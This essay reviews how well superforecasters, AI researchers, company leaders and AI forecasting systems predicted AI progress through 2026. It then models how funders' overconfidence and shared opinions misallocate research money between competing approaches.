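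By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Test on which AI achieved the result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
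| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, gold-medal standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' Brier scores on these results averaged 0.82 and the experts' averaged 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works well for elections and treaties. But no AI had won an olympiad gold medal by 2022, so this habit gave them a very low starting point.

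The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. So general skepticism about new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

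Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

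The no-change rule can look better than it is. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. In every quiet year, a forecaster who says 0% scores slightly better than one who correctly says 2%. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, their total Brier scores are 1.00 and 0.98 (lower is better), so even then the forecaster who understood the danger is barely ahead. The institute likewise thinks the simple rules did well partly because many of its questions were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that change slowly.

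The organisers had also hoped that scores on short-range forecasts would help people decide whose views on long-range risks to trust. The scores didn't help, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. They therefore don't support either the view that AI is very dangerous or the view that it isn't.

### What AI researchers expected

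The organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the field's progress in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

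The date had moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then came forward 13 years, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys. But the average date for the 32 tasks that appeared in both came forward by only one year, with researchers expecting 21 tasks sooner and 11 later. If researchers had learned something specific about how fast AI was improving, we would expect the dates for tasks such as writing songs or folding laundry to have moved more.

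The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later than the forecast for every task, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents who got the occupations question had just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made full automation seem harder. Those who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

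Even reversing a question changes the answer. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave its chance of happening within a set number of years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date gives both groups equal weight. To combine the replies, researchers also have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then pool the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

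These problems don't seem to come from careless surveying. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, kept the invitation vague and paid those who replied, and 15% responded. Its *FAQ* on the method still recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. It argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, so many fairly well-informed guesses are better than one person's unstated guess.

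The clearest miss is in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing open problem by around 2050. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which an American institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In a December 2024 round with over 1,000 respondents, the median date was about 2054, so a year of rapid progress had apparently not brought the expected date any closer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the problems, about the equations of fluid flow.

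The researchers who forecast an even chance by 2054 may also have given 2026 a few per cent, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. But a policymaker who planned around 2054 would have been 28 years out on a forecast less than two years old.

Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey with the state of AI about six years later and judged the predictions for 32 milestones "just right" overall. A less favourable assessment, co-written by the journalist Kelsey Piper, found that the language models of 2022 and 2023 surprised both researchers and superforecasters. Both assessments could be right, because the survey's milestones also included tasks other than language, such as folding laundry and playing Angry Birds.

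In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel to question the same people repeatedly over three years, which makes changes in their opinions easier to see. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers.

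Individual forecasts varied widely around the median. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Most of the panel's forecasts were also far more cautious than the warnings about superintelligence from the heads of AI companies.

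### Scoring the forecasts of 2025

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined that panel in August 2025. Some critics had accused him of falling for company hype earlier in the year, when he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked what he and others had predicted against the following 18 months. These are some of the comparisons:

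| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
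| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical panel member was even further off. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks only his revenue forecast may prove too high.

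Forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and he says there hasn't been one. A funder who knew only that AI was improving faster than expected could easily have predicted a large change.

One set of forecasts for 2025 was mostly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey respondents' median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their median forecasts were 13 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills.

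However, some of this accuracy came from a late correction. In December 2024, while the survey was still collecting answers, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts. They were also considerably more optimistic than the members of Todd's panel, who had more recent information, so forecasts seem to depend on who answers a survey as well as when.

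Company leaders were the main group to overestimate AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, lists three missed predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. Altman's miss is debatable, because by September 2025 programmers were spending over $500 million a year on Anthropic's coding agent. The website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so their low success rate (one of the five settled by September 2026) is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders usually are.

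Todd thinks leaders' forecasts of AI progress were only slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who heard a leader promise a development in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

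### Time horizons, and a forecast that lasted seven weeks

Test scores are hard to extrapolate partly because they stop at 100%. METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that an AI model completes half the time, has no such limit. The 80% horizon in Todd's comparison requires a model to succeed 80% of the time, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, used these horizons to forecast how long the best model's horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the best model would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress seemed to have sped up recently, she raised her median guess to 24 hours. She thought there was a 20% chance of less than about 15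 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

In February METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year on the sort of tasks METR had been using.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a capable model, and it had often guessed how long they would take people instead of timing anyone. Cotra put more weight on the model's results on individual tasks. METR thought 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time.

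Her revised forecast may not have been the better one. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original 24 and far below 100. But METR measured this on a new and harder set of tasks, so the result doesn't show which forecast was right about the old ones. Cotra had warned in March that it might be impossible to measure the true figure by the end of the year.

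She also doubted that horizons would mean much once they reached several weeks. Fixing a small bug may take an hour of work that can't be usefully divided between people, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. So an AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to do a year's, if other AIs divided up the project and kept good records. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project need to understand the whole of it. But it might work for many software projects, and extrapolating from past horizons wouldn't predict the change.

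### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might become far more intelligent than people by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the group's own predictions for the first year by estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 50%, for example, would mean a change expected to take six months took twelve.

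In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% as more data came in. At 65%, events that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after 32 months, near the end of 2027.

The average combines predictions that were too high with others that were too low. The scenario predicted that scores on a test of fixing real software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but they reached 74.5%. AI also sped up research at AI companies less than the scenario assumed. But OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

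The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace on a graph that the group published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model that was supposed to produce the graph. The graders were marking their own work, but they published all their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet for others to check.

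A detailed scenario is still a good forecast by the standards of this subject if events move at 75% of the pace it predicted. Todd also points out that this scenario described the single course of events its writers found most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts.

Kokotajlo had made a similar attempt in 2021, in the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the essay's technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents. Its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't hold up. Nardo argues that such forecasters did well by extrapolating straight lines on graphs when others found the implications absurd, and that this method doesn't work for politics, which increasingly affects what happens with AI.

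### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd gives three reasons for his misses. The first is that he expected progress to slow down again. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Cotra did much the same in January 2026, when she raised her forecast only from just under 20 hours to 24.

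Forecasting a pace between the long-run trend and the recent one is usually sensible, since a short burst of progress is weak evidence of a lasting change. Sempere suggests that forecasters may also have become used to a long period of fairly slow technological change, as start-ups became used to low interest rates.

Todd also misread percentage scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as two points of progress, when it may take as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose an AI's odds of solving a problem double every three months, starting from a score of 2%. After three months it scores about 4%. Extending those two scores in a straight line gives about 17% after two years, but eight doublings of the odds give 84%. A test that seems nearly beyond AI's reach during the first year is therefore mostly solved by the end of the second.

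The third mistake was to treat new discoveries as a separate barrier. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new insight. The worry was reasonable, since high scores on one kind of test often don't predict success at something else. But in mathematics the gap turned out to be small, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

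Forecasters also left too little room for surprises. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various results in 2027. On a question about competitive programming, people could give a range as wide as 0 to 100%, but their ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that at most half can contain the result, whatever it is.

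### One mistake or many?

Most of these misses happened because language models improved faster than people expected. Someone who got that wrong would have been wrong about the mathematics tests, the programming tests and the revenue together, so the misses are not all separate evidence that forecasters are bad at predicting AI.

How strongly the tournament results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' depends on whether the four AI results were related. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' imply one in 500, so the results favour the experts by a factor of about 65. If a single cause lay behind all four, the chance of all of them could be as high as that of the least likely one, the olympiad medal, to which the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The factor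 then falls to about four. Giving a 2.3% chance to something that then happens is a bad result, but good forecasters sometimes do it too.

The timing of the scoring also matters. A prediction that AI won't solve a problem before 2050 can be proved wrong in any year until then, while a prediction that AI will solve it by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030. Scoring both in 2026 can therefore reveal failures only among the pessimists. The company leaders' predictions are an exception because they had short deadlines, and several failed.

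These points are a better excuse for one bad year than for several in a row. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, although some experts disagree that there is a problem. Forecasters who saw their previous year's errors had a chance to correct them. If they expect to move their dates earlier again next year, they should move them now. Todd says he had corrected the first two of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. It would be fair to treat the misses within any one year as close to a single error, and their repetition from year to year as evidence of a real bias. That bias may not last now that people know about it.

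### Forecasts made by AI

AI can now make forecasts itself. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of AI programs with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. The AI team trailed by 20 points on Metaculus's scale in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI program.

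*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest in August. It also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled people on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that superforecasters still led that test, especially on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and its article is undated, so it may describe earlier results.

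An AI that forecasts as well as the best people would be very useful to a funder, who could get hundreds of estimates in an afternoon. But AI forecasters have had the same trouble predicting AI progress as people have. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, but it solved one within months.

AI forecasters have also been weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a result is if a certain policy goes ahead. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these. The experts he spoke to thought the AI forecasters had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. A funder needs conditional forecasts to compare what would happen with and without a grant.

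### Timelines in late 2026

If horizons kept doubling at the pace METR reported in November, the best public models would go from 27 hours to about 270 in a year. If horizons went back to doubling about every seven months, roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025, they would reach about 90 hours. So even someone who trusts the measure completely can be off by a factor of three after a year, depending on which past period they extrapolate from.

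The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the easier step of automating all coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

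Their main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is a more direct reason to revise the forecasts than a rising test score, because faster research could make AI improve faster. But it is only one estimate about one company, and the forecasts could move back if it turns out to be wrong.

Other published estimates are much later, although they use different definitions and most are older. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the median expert surveyed gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. The 2023 survey's estimate of 2047 falls in the same range. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped run the first of these surveys, would affirm by 2030 that artificial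 general intelligence exists.

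## How does unrecognised ignorance send research money to the wrong places?

Overconfidence, which worsens a forecaster's Brier score, also leads funders to pay for the wrong research. The cost depends on how far their confidence exceeds the evidence, and it can be estimated with a small model.

### Two approaches and one budget

The model adapts one that the philosopher Kitcher (1990) used in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* to study how scientists should divide their work. A funder has a budget of 100 to divide between two approaches to a problem, A and B, only one of which can work. Spending x on the right approach solves the problem with probability 1 − e^(−x/50). The first 50 units spent on it give a 63% chance of success, and the next 50 raise that only to 86%.

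Let p be the chance that A is the right approach. If the funder spends x on A and the rest on B,

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−x/50)) + (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−(100 − x)/50))

At even odds the best plan is an equal split. Whichever approach is right then receives 50, so the chance of success is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. A funder with more faith in A should move money there until the last unit does as much good on A as it would on B, which happens when

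x = 50 + 25 × ln(p/(1 − p))

For a funder who is 70% sure of A, this gives 71 for A and 29 for B. For one who is 90% sure, it gives 105 for A, which is more than the whole budget, so A gets everything. The same happens whenever the funder is more than about 88% sure of A.

Now suppose the evidence supports only even odds, whatever these funders believe. The 71–29 split succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.44, or 60%. Putting everything on A succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.86, or 43%.

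| Funder's confidence in A | Spent on A | Success if the evidence supports even odds | Success if the confidence is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 63% | 63% |
| 70% | 71 | 60% | 66% |
| 90% | 100 | 43% | 78% |

Mild overconfidence costs three percentage points, because moving a little money away from an equal split hardly matters. Strong overconfidence costs 20.

Too little confidence also lowers the chance of success. If 90% confidence in A is justified, backing A succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 63% for an equal split. Always spreading the money would therefore mean ignoring good evidence.

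A funder who can't tell whether 90% is justified can reasonably plan for a figure between 50% and 90%. If the two seem equally likely to be right, they average 70%, so the funder should spend 71 on A. That plan succeeds 60% of the time if the evidence supports even odds, three points below the best plan for that case. If the evidence supports 90%, it succeeds 73% of the time, five points below the best.

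None of this shows how often real funders overrate their knowledge, which depends partly on how well reviewers can pick winners.

### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision is expected to improve the outcome. If two approaches are equally likely to be the right one, a funder who splits 100 between them has a 63% chance of success. A funder who knew the right one could have the same chance by spending 50 on it, so the knowledge is worth up to 50, half the budget. If it cost only 20, the funder could spend the other 80 on the right approach and succeed 80% of the time.

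Real tests sometimes give the wrong answer. If a test identifies the right approach four times out of five, the funder can reach a 63% chance of success with 78 units, so the test is worth at most 22 units. That is less than half the value of a perfect test, but still a large share of the budget.

Overconfident funders will underpay for such tests. A funder who is 90% sure that A is the right approach expects to succeed 78% of the time without a test. Matching that would take 75 units if the right approach were known, so this funder would pay at most 25 for a perfect test. But if the evidence supports only even odds, the plan really succeeds 43% of the time. Spending 28 units on the right approach would do as well, so the test is actually worth up to 72 to this funder. A funder who is certain of A would pay nothing for it.

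Failure doesn't correct the mistake quickly either. Suppose the funder who began 90% confident in A spends all 100 on it and gets nowhere. Even if A is right, there was a 14% chance of that happening. The funder should now compare 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.12, with the 0.10 originally given to B, so A still looks slightly more likely, at 55%.

Nelson suggested running rival projects side by side in the early, cheaper stages of development, as one way to buy information. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out the numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Finishing a poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force finishes only one design,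 choosing a good one if it has one.

| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average by making the expensive outcome less likely. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, building three is best.

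Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs in turn. The air force could build one prototype, abandon it if the design is poor, and start another, up to three times. This costs $80.4 million on average, less than any plan in the table, but takes 65.7 months. Building two at once is worth the extra money only if a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars. So uncertainty justifies parallel projects only when the funder is also in a hurry.

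In their hurry to build the atomic bomb, American officials at first supported five ways of making the explosive material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Scherer notes that opinion about which method was best changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. Gaseous diffusion, together with electromagnetic separation, helped to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The centrifuge proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled its plant in November 1942. A year earlier, they could have spent the whole budget on it with respectable expert support.

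### Which approach to try first

When a funder tries approaches in turn, the most promising one is not always the best to try first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of a company that wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only the best process it finds. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one year, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The omega process costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Money loses 10% of its value for each year of waiting.

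Developing alpha alone is worth 55.5, and developing omega alone is worth only 19.7. Yet the company does slightly better by starting with omega, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. This is because the company can stop without paying for alpha if omega succeeds, and can still develop alpha if omega fails.

Weitzman's general rule gives each project a "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that would make the funder indifferent between taking it and trying the project. The funder tries the project with the highest price first, and stops once it has a result better than the price of everything left. When a project either succeeds or yields nothing, and waiting costs nothing, the formula is

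reservation price = reward − cost ÷ probability of success

Suppose two projects each cost 10. One has a 50% chance of earning 40, and the other has a 10% chance of earning 200. Both have an expected profit of 10, but their reservation prices are 20 and 100, so a funder should try the long shot first.

This advantage comes from the size of the reward. If every project has the same reward, Weitzman's rule is to start with the one with the highest chance of success per dollar. A and B in the two-approach model have the same reward, so a funder who is 70% sure of A should start there. After spending 42 on A without success, the funder should consider A and B equally likely to work and split the remaining 58 equally between them. The final split is again 71–29, but spending in stages saves money if A works early.

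Weitzman's rule also doesn't allow for working on several projects at once, abandoning one halfway, or learning about one project from the result of another. If the company could develop only one process, alpha would be the right choice.

Scherer's earlier work suggests a way to combine trying approaches one after another with trying several at once. In one of his examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one works within six rounds. The cheapest schedule starts with six projects and, after each round without a success, increases the number to 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17. Most of the projects are scheduled for the later rounds, and there is a good chance that an earlier success will make those rounds unnecessary.

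### Why a community should divide its work

Kitcher was interested in what happens when many scientists each choose their own method. In his main story, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs give an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem", because only model-building could have succeeded.

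Each chemist in the story reads the evidence correctly but asks which method is better, when the community needs to know where one more chemist would help most. Kitcher makes the same point with the eighteenth-century theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. He imagines that the evidence favoured it by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If all chemists worked on whichever theory was ahead, they would all change sides that day. In the two-approach model, the best split at odds of 51 to 49 is also 51 to 49, which succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 44% when everyone works on the favourite.

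A scientist can therefore believe that A is more likely and still have good reason to work on B. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks their stubbornness helped geology, even if it was unreasonable.

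Ambition can have the same effect. Suppose 100 scientists all think A has a 60% chance of being right, and each wants a prize that will go to one person on the winning side. If everyone works on A, each has a 0.52% chance of the prize. Anyone who moved to B would have a 0.79% chance. People will keep moving until about 74 are left on A, which gives the community a 63% chance of success instead of 52%. But if they all think A has a 70% chance of being right, staying gives each a 0.61% chance of the prize and moving gives 0.59%, so nobody moves and the prize doesn't spread them out.

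The case for dividing the work also depends on each extra unit of effort adding less than the one before. Kitcher also considers approaches that make little progress until they have a critical mass of workers. Suppose, using his formula, that each approach needs 150 units of effort to reach its full potential and the community has only 100. At even odds, putting everything on one approach succeeds 37% of the time, while splitting the effort succeeds 26% of the time. A funder considering two particle accelerators, with enough money for most of one, should probably pick one even without knowing which is better.

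Kitcher accepts that his scientists know the probabilities far more exactly than real ones do. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions in models like Kitcher's leads to qualitatively different behaviour, according to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. That is a good reason not to rely on prizes to spread scientists out. It is a weaker objection to the argument that a community should want them spread out when returns diminish, because that argument doesn't depend on how individuals behave.

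### Shared opinions and rounded probabilities

Funders can face the same problem as Kitcher's chemists. Suppose ten foundations have 10 units each, and all correctly think that A has a 60% chance of being right. Each foundation, considering only its own money, does best by putting all of it on A. Together they then have a 52% chance of success, but a 60–40 split of the same money would give them a 64% chance.

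A foundation that noticed what the others were doing would choose B. If nine foundations have already put 90 units into A, the last 10 units would raise the chance of success by 1.8 percentage points if spent on A and by 7.3 points if spent on B. B is therefore about four times as good a use of the money, even though it is less likely to work. A small funder needs to know where other funders' money is going as well as which approach is most likely to work.

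Overconfidence does much less harm when people disagree. If five of the foundations were wrongly certain of A and the other five wrongly certain of B, their money would be split equally between the two, but if all ten were certain of A, none would go to B. Unfortunately, funders often learn from the same sources. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin pointed out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that many scientific problems, and many of the possible approaches to them, are public knowledge. Ten foundations that read the same papers and consult the same experts may all hold nearly the same opinion.

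People also round small probabilities down to zero, as listeners might have done with Fermi's "remote possibility". A funder with a budget of 100 who gives B a 10% chance should spend nothing on it, so rounding that chance down to zero doesn't change how the money is divided. But it removes any reason to run a test, even though a perfect one would be worth up to 25.

Rounding down matters more when the budget is larger. With 400 units, spending everything on A succeeds 90% of the time, and the extra money can't raise that because A has only a 90% chance of being right. Spending 145 of the 400 units on B instead raises the chance of success to 99%. A national science budget should therefore include approaches that a small foundation would be right to ignore.

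This error also matters more when the prize is larger. In Weitzman's example, a company that treated omega's 20% chance as zero would lose very little, because alpha alone is worth 55.5 and the best plan is worth 56.3. If omega's possible saving were 1,000 instead of 240, the best plan would be worth about 182, and the same error would lose more than two-thirds of that value.

### When the bottleneck is somewhere else

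A funder may also leave out the right approach because it has misunderstood what is holding the work back. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is happening with AI. They think AI companies, science funders and policymakers are trying to produce research faster when production isn't what limits progress. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

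They start from the premise that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while progress stayed level or slowed on every available measure. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The share of Nobel-winning work that was less than 20 years old when it won fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015.

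Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the overproduction of papers is part of the cause. Researchers can read only so many papers, so when too many appear, they concentrate on well-known work and are likely to miss unusual ideas. Universities also reward frequent publication, which makes a risky project that might yield one paper in five years a poor career choice. If this is right, a tool that makes papers easier to write will make the problem worse.

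Some evidence suggests that AI raises output in this way. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who adopted language models to draft papers produced 24% to 89% more of them, depending on their field and background. It also found an influx of manuscripts with complex language and weak content. But these scientists cited a wider range of earlier work, which doesn't fit well with the idea that AI concentrates attention on famous papers. By contrast, the essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study that found AI-assisted research covered a smaller set of topics.

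Even an AI tool that never makes mistakes could lower the quality of individual papers. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, modelled a scientist who explores an idea, decides whether to pursue it, does the minimum needed to publish, and then chooses how much longer to spend improving the paper. If AI speeds up the exploring or the minimum work, the scientist's time becomes more valuable because the next project will bring results sooner, so the best response is to spend less time improving each paper. If AI speeds up the improving, papers become more thorough. A funder who wants better research, not just more of it, should therefore favour tools for extra checks and follow-up experiments over tools for drafting and formatting.

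The claim that science has slowed is less secure than the claim that output has grown. One of the best-known studies supporting a slowdown, published in 2023, found that papers had become less "disruptive". A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that any cited paper with no recorded references gets the highest score. Such records became rarer over time, and without them the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost vanished. When they checked 100 of these papers, 93 did have references that the database had missed.

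Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, reply with an inventory of 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Three of the team also wrote the 2023 study, so they are defending their own result. But some of the studies compare the text of patents or the features of cars instead of using citations, so missing references can't explain all of the decline. One study in the inventory found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that extra papers have brought few extra breakthroughs.

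The extra papers may not be to blame. Discoveries may be getting harder, in which case producing research faster could be the right response. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this explanation because new fields keep opening up with easy problems of their own, but they admit there is no consensus on the cause. Funders therefore lack good evidence about whether faster production or better checking and selection would address the real limit. If the two are about equally likely, finding out which it is would be very valuable. According to the essay, research on how science works receives a fraction of one percent of science funding. The model's figure of half the budget would still be far too high a target, because nobody has a test that could settle the question.

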